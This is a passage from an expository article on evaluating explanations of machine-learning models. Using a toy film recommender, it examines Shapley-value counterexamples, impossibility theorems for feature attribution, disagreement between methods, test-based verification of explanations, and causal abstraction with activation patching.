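Removal tests and AXE, a framework proposed by Rawal and colleagues, differ on whether night mode counts as "used". AXE rates an attribution by how well its highest-ranked inputs predict the model's output across unaltered real cases. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs that removal tests can create, but AXE cannot distinguish night mode from the late hour. That may not matter to someone who only wants to anticipate the model's outputs, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what would change if they turned night mode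 off. Night mode isn't a model-supported factor, so an explanation that names it is unfaithful.

The reverse mistake is easy to overlook. If the recommender used night mode and ignored the clock, "because it's late" would sound right to almost every user, but it would be obviously wrong for someone who keeps night mode on at noon.

### Why naming everything scores well

In the table of rationales for user 2, {D, L, S}, which names every input, scores best on both metrics. Removing an input never raises film A's score, so adding an input to a rationale can't worsen the rationale's score on either metric. A list of everything the model might have used would pass, but the user would learn almost nothing from it.

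The usual remedy is to compare only rationales of the same length. Researchers can also measure brevity separately. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit that scores attributions for text classifiers on faithfulness, on how much they concentrate importance on a few words, and on agreement with reasons people marked. They compared eight methods on film reviews. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions backwards through a neural network, did best overall on the faithfulness metrics. Integrated Gradients gave the most concise explanations, and SHAP's matched the human reasons best.

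A stricter remedy is to require that every named input be needed for the explanation to work. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) bases its argument against Shapley values on this requirement.

### Proofs that Shapley values can credit the wrong inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. This requirement is stricter than the sufficiency metric, which tries only one replacement for each missing input. Each set must also be minimal, so dropping any input from it breaks the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

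For the prediction that film A ranks first for user 2, the minimal sets are {L} and {S}, because film A ranks first whenever z is 1. The documentary habit is irrelevant to this prediction, although it changes both films' scores.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that an irrelevant input can have a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero. They used exact Shapley values, replacing a missing input with an average over all its possible values, so approximation error doesn't explain the result.

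Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x₂, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

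With neither input known, the average output is 0.75. Learning that x₁ is 1 raises it by 0.25, to 1. If x₂ is already known to be 1, the average is 1.25, and learning x₁ lowers it by 0.25, to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets zero credit. Learning x₂ first raises the average from 0.75 to 1.25, and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets half of that 0.5 gain, or 0.25. All of x₂'s credit comes from rows where x₁ is 0, but the attribution is meant to explain a case where x₁ is 1. Using a reference value of 0 instead of the average doesn't fix this example, because x₁ then gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1.

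Huang and Marques-Silva's general proofs show how to build such models with more inputs. Here is their recipe for a yes/no model that gives credit to an irrelevant input:

1. Choose two different yes/no rules, such that whenever the stricter one outputs 1, the looser one does too. An example is "x₁ and x₂" with "x₁".
2. Add an input that selects the rule. The model uses the stricter rule when the new input is 0 and the looser one when it is 1.
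3. Explain a case where the new input is 1 and both rules output 0.

The new input is irrelevant in that case. Any values that force the looser rule to output 0 also force the stricter rule to do so, so the guarantee never needs to specify which rule is in use. But the looser rule outputs 1 more often, so setting the new input to 1 raises the average output and gives that input a Shapley value above zero. In the example, with x₁ and x₂ both 0, its Shapley value is 0.083.

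The example of a relevant input with a value of zero uses two copies of one rule, each with its own inputs, and another input that selects the copy. If both copies receive the same values, the selector's gains and losses cancel out, so its value is zero. This example is less damaging than it sounds, because switching the selector alone doesn't change the output. The selector counts as relevant only because some of the minimal sets include it.

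In another of their models, the irrelevant input gets the largest value. The model has four inputs and outputs 1 when the fourth is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four are 1, the output is 0, and the first three inputs guarantee this whatever the fourth is. Those three each get −0.12, and the fourth gets 0.17.

### How much the proofs establish

The proofs give little indication of how often these problems occur in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva calculated the minimum number of yes/no functions with each problem. These minimums grow extremely fast as inputs are added, but so does the number of possible functions. With five inputs, at least about 65,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions have an irrelevant input that receives credit. They describe the bounds as loose, so the true share could be far higher, and they leave its size as an open question.

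An early objection was that the counterexamples were all yes/no classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answered it using models with more than two classes and inputs that can take more than two values. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the result to models whose output can't jump suddenly when the input changes slightly.

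A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant input is never needed to keep or change a prediction, so the smallest set of changes that produces a different prediction never includes a change to such an input. They also point out that earlier advocates of Shapley values promised a contribution of 0 for any input without influence.

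The 0.25 for x₂ correctly measures how much learning x₂ raises the expected output, averaged over the cases where x₁ is and isn't already known. But a person who reads "x₂ added 0.25 to your result" will take it as a statement about their own case, where x₂ made no difference. A nonzero Shapley value therefore isn't enough to show that an input affected the output, and that claim needs a separate intervention to support it.

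*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by the same group of researchers, traces the problem to the quantity that Shapley's formula divides. *The Explanation Game* (2025), also by this group, proposes keeping the formula and changing that quantity. In the new version, a set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, so irrelevant inputs always get zero. In the two-input example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For film A's first place with user 2, D gets nothing and L and S get a half each, which is a sensible way to treat redundant inputs.

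However, this version's values are never negative, so they can't show that an input worked against the prediction. A guarantee is also hard to check for a large model, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, can check it on a sample of cases instead.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the standard SHAP tool on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. They reported "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed, with an average overlap of 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Low overlap shows that the two tools disagree, but it counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts guarantees as the right standard.

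### Attribution methods on models with known answers

A more direct check is to run attribution methods on models where researchers already know which inputs matter, but it is difficult to be sure of this. *AGOP-IxG*, a 2026 benchmark, includes a dataset in which five of the twenty inputs determine the answer and the rest are noise. It takes the correct attributions from the formula behind the data, but a network trained on that data may have learned something slightly different. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines the correct attributions through interventions on the model's inputs.

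Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoided the problem by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network had one known behaviour. They obtained the correct attributions by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0, and tested each method on 1,000 cases in each of five trials. The following are mean squared errors on four of the networks, where 0 is perfect:

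| Method | Weighted sum | Inputs that cancel others | Inputs that set others' weights | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |

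All six methods were perfect on the weighted sum, where each input contributes independently. Errors appeared when inputs interacted, and no method was best in every column. The last column is the closest to the film recommender, because max(L, S) is a logical OR. Input × gradient multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that point. It failed badly in the last column, probably because a slope only describes very small changes. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them is probably because one estimates them more accurately.

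Some of the smaller errors may not be mistakes. When two inputs act jointly, there's more than one reasonable way to divide the credit, and a method that divides it differently from Lee and colleagues will get a worse score. The ranking of the methods also changed on networks that they trained in the ordinary way. On these networks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling both had an error of 0.034 for the logical OR, and Kernel SHAP had 0.180.

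The benchmark also exposed a fault in the popular Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT. One of the networks had inputs that added the same amount to every class and so couldn't affect the prediction. Captum's version gave these inputs large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. When Lee and colleagues applied the method as its inventors had described it, the error fell to 0.

Another test used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, fine-tuned to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A good attribution should put all of its weight on that word. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one piece of text at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley value sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version that responded less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

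The simplest method did best because the trigger word had no substitute. If the prompt had contained two trigger words, either of which was enough to produce the reply, removing them one at a time would have left the reply unchanged. Both words would then have scored zero, as user 2's late hour and short sessions do.

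## Whether the explanation gives the direction of each effect correctly

User 1's habit of watching documentaries raised film A's score but reduced its lead over film B. The explanation "because you watch documentaries" therefore gives the right direction if it describes film A's score, but not if it describes the lead.

### Effects on a score, a decision and a ranking

To find an input's effect direction, researchers compare the model's output with the output they get after setting that input to a reference value. Write $x^{i \to r}$ for the user's inputs with input i set to the reference value r. The effect of input i on film A's score is

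$$e_i(A) = s_A(x) - s_A(x^{i \to r})$$

and a positive result means that the input raised the score. The ranking depends on the margin, which is film A's score minus film B's. The effect on the margin is therefore a difference of two effects:

$$e_i(A - B) = e_i(A) - e_i(B)$$

An input that raises film A's score still hurts film A in the ranking if it raises film B's score by more. In the film recommender, film A's margin over film B is −1.5D + 3z, so the documentary habit (D) always reduces that margin.

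Decisions usually depend on a threshold, which makes them different again. Suppose the service sends a notification about any film that scores at least 2. An input helped to cause the notification if the service would not have sent it without that input. For user 1, the three kinds of effect look like this:

| Input set to 0 | Film A's score | Notification about film A | Film A's margin over film B |
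|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary habit | 3 → 2 | Sent either way | 1.5 → 3 |
| Late evening | 3 → 1 | No longer sent | 1.5 → −1.5 |

The documentary habit raised film A's score, made no difference to the notification and hurt film A in the ranking. Late evening helped film A in every column.

In a ranking of more than two items, the direction of an effect can depend on which items are compared. If the service also offers film C, with a score of 0.5D + 0.5z, the documentary habit increases film A's lead over film C by 0.5 but cuts its lead over film B by 1.5. The claim that the habit "helped film A's ranking" is then true relative to film C but false relative to film B. *RankSHAP* (2024) points out that the classical Shapley framework can't be applied directly to a ranking, because it needs a single number and a ranking is an order. The margin is a single number, but it covers only one pair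 of items.

User 1's Shapley values for film A's score are 1 for D and 2 for L, but for the margin they are −1.5 and 3. A service that runs SHAP on film A's score and presents the result as the reason film A came first would get the direction of D's effect wrong, even though the SHAP values for the score are correct.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on social science to argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Its example is a classifier that labels a bird a crow. Pointing to the beak and feathers doesn't explain why the answer wasn't "magpie", because magpies have those too. The film example is a bit harder because user 1's documentary habit affects both scores by different amounts, adding 1 point to film A and 2.5 to film B, so an explanation can't drop it as common to both. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) handles this for image classifiers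 by giving each visual concept a signed contribution to the margin between two classes, then splitting that contribution into the effects on each class. For the documentary habit, the split would be +1 for film A and +2.5 for film B.

The difference between an effect on a film's score and an effect on its lead over a rival also matters in real recommenders. Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, looked for small sets of films in a user's history whose removal from the training data would put a different film first, and retrained the recommender to check each set. On one recommender, choosing films by their estimated effect on the top film's score succeeded for 54.2% of users and required removing 9.1 films on average. Choosing them by their estimated effect on the gap between the top film and a rival succeeded for 57.3% and required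 removing 4.7. Some of this reduction may come from trying several rivals and keeping the smallest set, but the first method clearly removed some films unnecessarily because they supported both candidates.

### Why the sign of an effect is hard to determine

Even for a single score, an input raises or lowers the score only relative to some other value of that input. If a model always predicts a higher risk of diabetes when blood glucose is higher, a reading of 110 raises the prediction compared with 90 and lowers it compared with 130.

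SHAP makes this comparison with a background dataset, as *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains, so a different background can reverse the sign of an effect. The paper discusses a variant, Counterfactual SHAP, whose background consists of cases that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might earn more than the average applicant but less than similar people who were approved. Their income could count in their favour with the usual background and against them with the counterfactual one, and both signs would be correct.

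Some effects change direction across an input's range. Suppose a model scores the risk of illness as (t − 37)², where t is body temperature in degrees Celsius. For someone at 36.5, a slightly higher temperature lowers the predicted risk, because the slope there is −1, but a rise to 39 increases it from 0.25 to 4. A method based on slopes and a test that makes the larger change would give opposite signs, and both would be correct because they measure different changes.

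Interactions can reverse signs too, even for yes/no inputs. Here is a version of the two-input example from Létoffé and colleagues, with the first output changed to −1.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, setting x₁ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, so x₁ lowers the output. Yet its Shapley value is +0.125 if SHAP averages over all possible values of a missing input. The value is positive because x₁ adds 2.5 to the output when x₂ is 0, which outweighs the 0.5 decrease in the row being explained.

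This is easy to overlook when reading an attribution. The medical paper *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses exact Shapley values and says that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output of the model". For x₁, this is true on average but false for the person in the last row.

### The impossibility theorems

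In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved that no refinement of these methods can remove the problem while keeping two of their most popular properties. They asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can infer how the model behaves near the case it explains, such as whether a slightly higher glucose reading would raise the prediction.

The theorems, which PNAS published in 2024, apply to attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness, the first of Lundberg and Lee's three properties, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

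The theorems also require the class of possible models to be rich enough that a model's behavior near one case doesn't determine its behavior elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

With only one input, completeness is enough to produce the result. Consider two models whose outputs follow straight lines between these points:

| Input | 0 (reference) | 4 | 5 (case to explain) | 6 |
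|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Falling model | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both models output 3 in the case to explain and 1 at the reference value. Completeness forces the attribution to be 2 for both.
2. Near 5, a higher input raises one model's output and lowers the other's.
3. Someone who sees only the attribution has the same evidence about both models. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. These always add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.
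4. A negative attribution is no more informative. If the rising model's output at 0 were 5 instead of 1, its attribution would be −2, but it would behave in exactly the same way near 5.

The argument extends to models with many inputs because SHAP in its usual form and Integrated Gradients are both linear in the model. If we add to any model a function of one input that is zero near the case and large elsewhere, both methods attribute the added function entirely to that input. We can therefore choose the function to give the input an attribution of any size and either sign without changing the model near the case.

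Limiting how steeply the output can change doesn't help, because neither model in the table has a slope steeper than 1. Rounding off the corners doesn't help either.

The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like the pair in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing.

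### What escapes the theorems, and the replies

An explanation of a linear model can give the direction of each effect correctly because each input's slope is the same everywhere. The gradient also gives the correct direction for very small changes, since it is the slope at the case being explained and its values don't have to add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Anyone who can run the model repeatedly can also check the direction by raising the input and seeing whether the output rises or falls.

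The theorems also don't show that the attributions are false. In the one-input example, the output does rise by 2 as the input goes from 0 to 5. The mistake is to treat that 2 as a prediction about small changes from 5, but many people want such a prediction from an explanation. For example, someone who learns that their debts counted against their loan application will probably want to know if paying off some of them would help.

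Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that imperfect methods are still worth using. It calls the opposite attitude "explainability perfectionism" and accepts the usual criticisms of SHAP and similar methods mainly as guidance for research. This argument is reasonable when an attribution only suggests what to investigate. It is a weak defence of telling an applicant the direction of an effect without checking it, because checking the effect of a specific change takes only one more run of the model.

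Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, are more pessimistic than Bilodeau and colleagues. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

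By this standard, even an exact gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point hardly restricts the function anywhere else. SHAP is also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both can become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple, such as one with shallow trees or with low slopes and curvature. The developer can also state that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

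Günther and colleagues conclude that current post-hoc explanations are "meaningless" without such guarantees. This conclusion is too strong for effect directions. If someone asks only about the effect of a tiny change to their own case, a correct gradient still gives the direction, but it is no reason to expect the same direction after a larger change.

### How often methods disagree about direction

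Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Nineteen said they would count it as a disagreement if two explanations gave an important input opposite signs. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

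To measure such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues take the k largest attributions from each of two explanations, a and b, ignoring their signs. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of inputs, then

$$\text{Sign agreement} = \frac{\bigl|\{\,i \in T_a \cap T_b : \operatorname{sign}(a_i) = \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\,\}\bigr|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement is stricter because an input counts only if it also has the same position in both lists. User 1's Shapley values for film A's score and for the margin both rank L first and D second, but the sign agreement between the two explanations is only 0.5.

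Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. On a neural network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods had a signed rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. This measure falls whenever two methods choose different words or order them differently, so it doesn't show how often the signs conflicted. On patches of photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a sign agreement of 0.92. They had about 95% of their top patches in common, so they nearly always agreed on the sign when they chose the same patch.

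*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) repeated such comparisons across many models and found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly on every task and measure, so avoiding one unreliable pair wouldn't solve the problem. Tools that estimate the same quantity can also disagree. In a credit example in *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP and LIME gave the youngest applicants' ages positive effects and several middle-to-higher age groups negative ones. Kernel SHAP, which computes Shapley values as TreeSHAP does, also gave the youngest ages positive effects but was close to neutral for the others.

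*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same reference values and treat missing inputs the same way. Otherwise the methods may be measuring different things, as the two sets of Shapley values for user 1 do.

Comparing the signs with a fixed answer key can also give wrong results. Some benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the key for every case, and Rawal and colleagues object that this rewards giving everyone the same explanation. If a linear model of diabetes risk has a positive coefficient for glucose, a patient with below-average glucose correctly gets a negative attribution, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

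### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

*XALIGN* treats matching signs from several methods as support for a conclusion about the model. But the methods can make the same mistake, and one recent experiment suggests that they often do. Xie and Al-Moubayed (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, as it processed film reviews. They broke the model's internal signals into thousands of features with an existing tool and trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method to attribute the classifiers' outputs to the features.

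To check the attributions, researchers increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change made the model favour "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three attribution methods' rankings of the features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP and Integrated Gradients correlated weakly with the size of the measured effects, at about 0.28. All three methods' correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

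For a linear classifier, the plain weights tracked direction fairly well (0.41) but not size, while SHAP tracked size (0.26) but not direction. SHAP probably missed direction because it multiplies each weight by the gap between a feature's activity and its background average. These gaps are positive for some reviews and negative for others, so they largely cancel when averaged, and the remaining sign is mostly noise. In a separate test, SHAP values for individual reviews matched direction better than the averaged values, but their correlations with the measured effects were still below 0.15.

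An important limitation of the study is that the attributions explained the added classifiers, whereas the interventions tested GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two. Even so, the attribution methods agreed with one another far better than with the measured effects.

### Testing directions by editing the state

The direct way to test a claimed direction is to change the input and measure the output that the claim is about. A claim about the score requires measuring the score, and a claim about the ranking requires measuring the margin.

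Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built such tests into a system called FAX. A language model first uses SHAP and other tools to draft an explanation of another model's decision. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and, for each doubtful one, plans an edit that should change the decision, or leave it the same, if the claim is true. It runs up to three tests per claim. The final explanation keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits the unresolved ones or presents them as uncertain.

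They evaluated FAX on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and meets monsters. Kim and colleagues trained three game-playing models with different rewards, so that one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the game-playing model would do after a particular edit to the game state. The researchers then made the edits and ran the game-playing model to see which predictions came true. The results are averages over 41 scenarios:

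| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Draft from tools, unchecked | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft reviewed by the language model, without tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft left the score almost unchanged, while testing the draft's claims more than doubled it. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on identical drafts, and FAX, which tests the claims, did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. It also used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for the unchecked draft.

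The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. The predictions depend on how a language model interprets each explanation, and an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. Kim and colleagues also didn't give another system the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims, so part of the gain may come just from seeing more of the model's behaviour.

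These tests required predicting the exact action, which is harder than predicting a direction. Kim and colleagues tested predictions of direction on classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A prediction was correct if the edit moved the classifier's probability the way the explanation implied, so a random explanation would score about 0.5. Predictions earned half credit when the edit moved the probability by less than 0.01, which is lenient when an explanation claims a direction for an input that has no effect.

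FAX scored 0.70, the same system without verification scored 0.71, and a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74. The language model could score this well because common knowledge is often enough to guess the direction of an effect. For example, high glucose is likely to raise the predicted risk in any reasonably accurate diabetes model.

To separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the classifier, the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it. Glucose then had no effect on the diabetes prediction, even though a language model might expect one. FAX scored 0.71 on the retrained classifiers, and the version without verification scored 0.67. The language model without access fell to 0.60 according to the results table, although the paper's discussion gives 0.68. With only 12 questions per dataset, a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence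 that verification improved the stated directions, so the evidence for FAX comes mainly from the game.

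## Whether the explanation describes the model's internal states

Suppose the film service tells user 1, "We put film A first because the system inferred that you want something short." By changing the inputs and rerunning the recommender, anyone can confirm that the late hour mattered and that it helped film A. That doesn't confirm that the system inferred anything. (Whether a service should have to mention such a state at all is a separate question.)

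The table of scores from earlier ranks the films for each user as the film recommender does, but its program never computes z. It calculates a row number, 4D + 2L + S, which ranges from 0 to 7, and reads the two films' scores from that row. The explanation "The system inferred that you want something short" is therefore true of the film recommender but, on an ordinary reading, false of the table.

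The two programs give the same output for every input, so no test on inputs can distinguish them. LIME, for example, has to explain them identically. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) object in *Causal Abstraction* that such a method reveals nothing about the steps between input and output.

### States a model contains and states it uses

Researchers have to look inside the model to check a claim about its internal states. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. If the probe is accurate, the property can be decoded from those activations.

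The table shows why this isn't enough. While the program runs, it holds the row number in memory. A probe only has to learn that rows 0 and 4 mean "doesn't want something short" and that all other rows mean "does". It would then be right about every user, even though the probe, rather than the program, would be computing z.

A model can also compute a state that doesn't affect its ranking. Suppose the film recommender works out whether it is the weekend for a statistics page, but neither film's score depends on the result. A probe would easily find the weekend flag, but "because it's the weekend" would be a false explanation of their ranking.

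*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised word representations, and found features that a model encoded but didn't use. The paper raises a similar concern about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into a large set of features. In one recent study, random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

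### Changing a latent state

The way to find out whether a model uses a state is to change the state and see what happens to the output. For the film recommender, it goes like this:

1. Run the recommender for someone with L = 0 and S = 0, and save the value of z, which is 0.
2. Start a run for user 1 and stop once the recommender has computed z, which is 1.
3. Replace the 1 with the saved 0, leaving D, L and S alone.
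4. Let the run finish. Film A now scores 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, and film B scores 2.5 − 0 = 2.5.

Film B moves into first place, so user 1's ranking did depend on z. Applying the same procedure to the weekend flag would change nothing.

In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, researchers save a signal from one run of a model and insert it into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They save one component's signal during that run, then insert it while the model completes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

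A successful patch shows that the model uses the state, but the label could still be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a state labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone could perfectly predict the effect of changing this state and still describe it incompletely.

### Causal abstraction

One patch tests one state in one case. To say that a model carries out a whole described computation, such as "it works out whether the user wants something short, then scores the films", researchers need a standard for the complete description. Causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues develop it, supplies one. It has three conditions:

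1. Each variable in the description has its own group of parts inside the model. The groups can't overlap, and researchers ignore any parts left over.
2. A fixed translation turns the values in each group into a value of the matching variable.
3. Intervening on the model and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching intervention in the description.

If i is an intervention on the model, ω(i) is the matching intervention in the description and τ is the translation, the third condition is

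$$\tau(\text{model after } i) = \text{description after } \omega(i)$$

A neural network wouldn't have a part called z. Suppose it has two neurons instead, h₁ = L + S and h₂ = max(0, L + S − 1), and the film scores use the difference between them:

| L | S | h₁ | h₂ | z = h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The group for z consists of both neurons, and the last column gives the translation. With eight possible inputs, there are 64 ways to copy the neurons' values from one run into another. In all 64, the network gives the scores that the description predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that match the prediction, is therefore 100%.

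Some wrong descriptions can be ruled out without running a swap. Suppose someone claims that the two neurons represent "it's late". The neurons take the values 1 and 0 both for User 1, who is watching late, and for a midday user with short sessions. No fixed translation can turn the same pair of values into "late" for one user and "not late" for the other.

The table also does badly if its row number is taken to represent z. Copying the row number from another run copies that user's documentary habit, D, as well, so the scores match the description only when both users have the same D, which is the case in 32 of the 64 swaps.

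Geiger and colleagues work through a larger example, a network that reports whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They set its weights by hand so that it compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. The 81 possible inputs allow more than half a million single and double swaps, and the network gave the predicted output for all of them. For a network trained on the same task, reading the weights did not show whether it worked this way. A method called distributed alignment search found the comparisons by learning a rotation of the network's internal signals that gave each comparison its own set of coordinates.

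Explanations rarely match the internal states of large models exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on these models as a search for approximate abstractions. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate abstraction by a score that depends on which interventions researchers try, how they measure a mismatch and how they combine the results.

### Interventions that create impossible states

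Interventions can mislead because they can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Suppose a researcher copies only h₁ from user 2's run into the run of a documentary watcher for whom L and S are both 0. The network then has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, and film A scores 5, although no real user's score for it exceeds 3. The researcher might conclude that h₁ can add four points to a film's score, but that effect occurs only because the intervention separated two neurons that normally change together.

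Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem by using only values that some real input produces and by copying the whole group. They can still create unusual combinations, such as L = 1 and z = 0 after the patch on user 1, which never occurs in a normal run. This is harmless in the film recommender because the scores depend only on D and z, and many real users have D = 1 and z = 0. But in a large network, later layers may receive information about the late hour by another route, and nobody can be sure how they'll respond when the two signals conflict.

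### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues found a less obvious way for a patch to mislead. Researchers often patch a single direction in a model's internal signals instead of a whole component, because a concept may be spread over many neurons. If v is the direction (a vector of length 1), a and b are the signals in the two runs, and the researcher patches from a into b, the new signal is

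$$b_{\text{patched}} = b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v$$

Suppose a different recommender has two internal numbers. One, u, is 1 when it is late and −1 otherwise, but no score depends on it. The other, w, is 0 for every real user, although film A's score would rise by 2w if w changed. The late hour therefore has no effect on anyone's ranking.

If we now patch from a late run, (u, w) = (1, 0), into a midday run, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the formula adds (1, 1) to the midday signal and gives (0, 1). Film A gains two points because the patch turns a real difference in u into a change in w, which was dormant. The gain would be the same if the recommender stored the late hour along the diagonal and used it. Copying both numbers instead gives (1, 0) and leaves film A's score unchanged.

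This also happens in language models. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should complete this sentence with "Juana". They used distributed alignment search on a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task, and the search still found a direction that seemed to carry the names' positions.

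In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found another direction, in the main channel that carries signals between layers, and confirmed through further experiments on the mechanism that the model used it, so they don't dismiss patching as useless. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that this definition of an illusion would also reject some intuitively correct explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is mainly about what to call an illusion. Either way, a patch that works along one direction is much better evidence if swapping the whole component also changes the output.

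### Many descriptions of one network

A more fundamental problem with causal abstraction is that the result can depend on what the researcher chooses to stand for z. The table failed when the whole row number stood for z. But a researcher could divide the row number by 4 and copy only the remainder between runs. The quotient is D, and the remainder encodes L and S. The scores would then match the description in all 64 swaps, and the table would pass as a program that infers whether a user wants something short.

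The table also passes the test under a rival description, in which the researcher splits the row number into three parts instead. In this description, the table tracks the late hour and the short sessions separately and never combines them.

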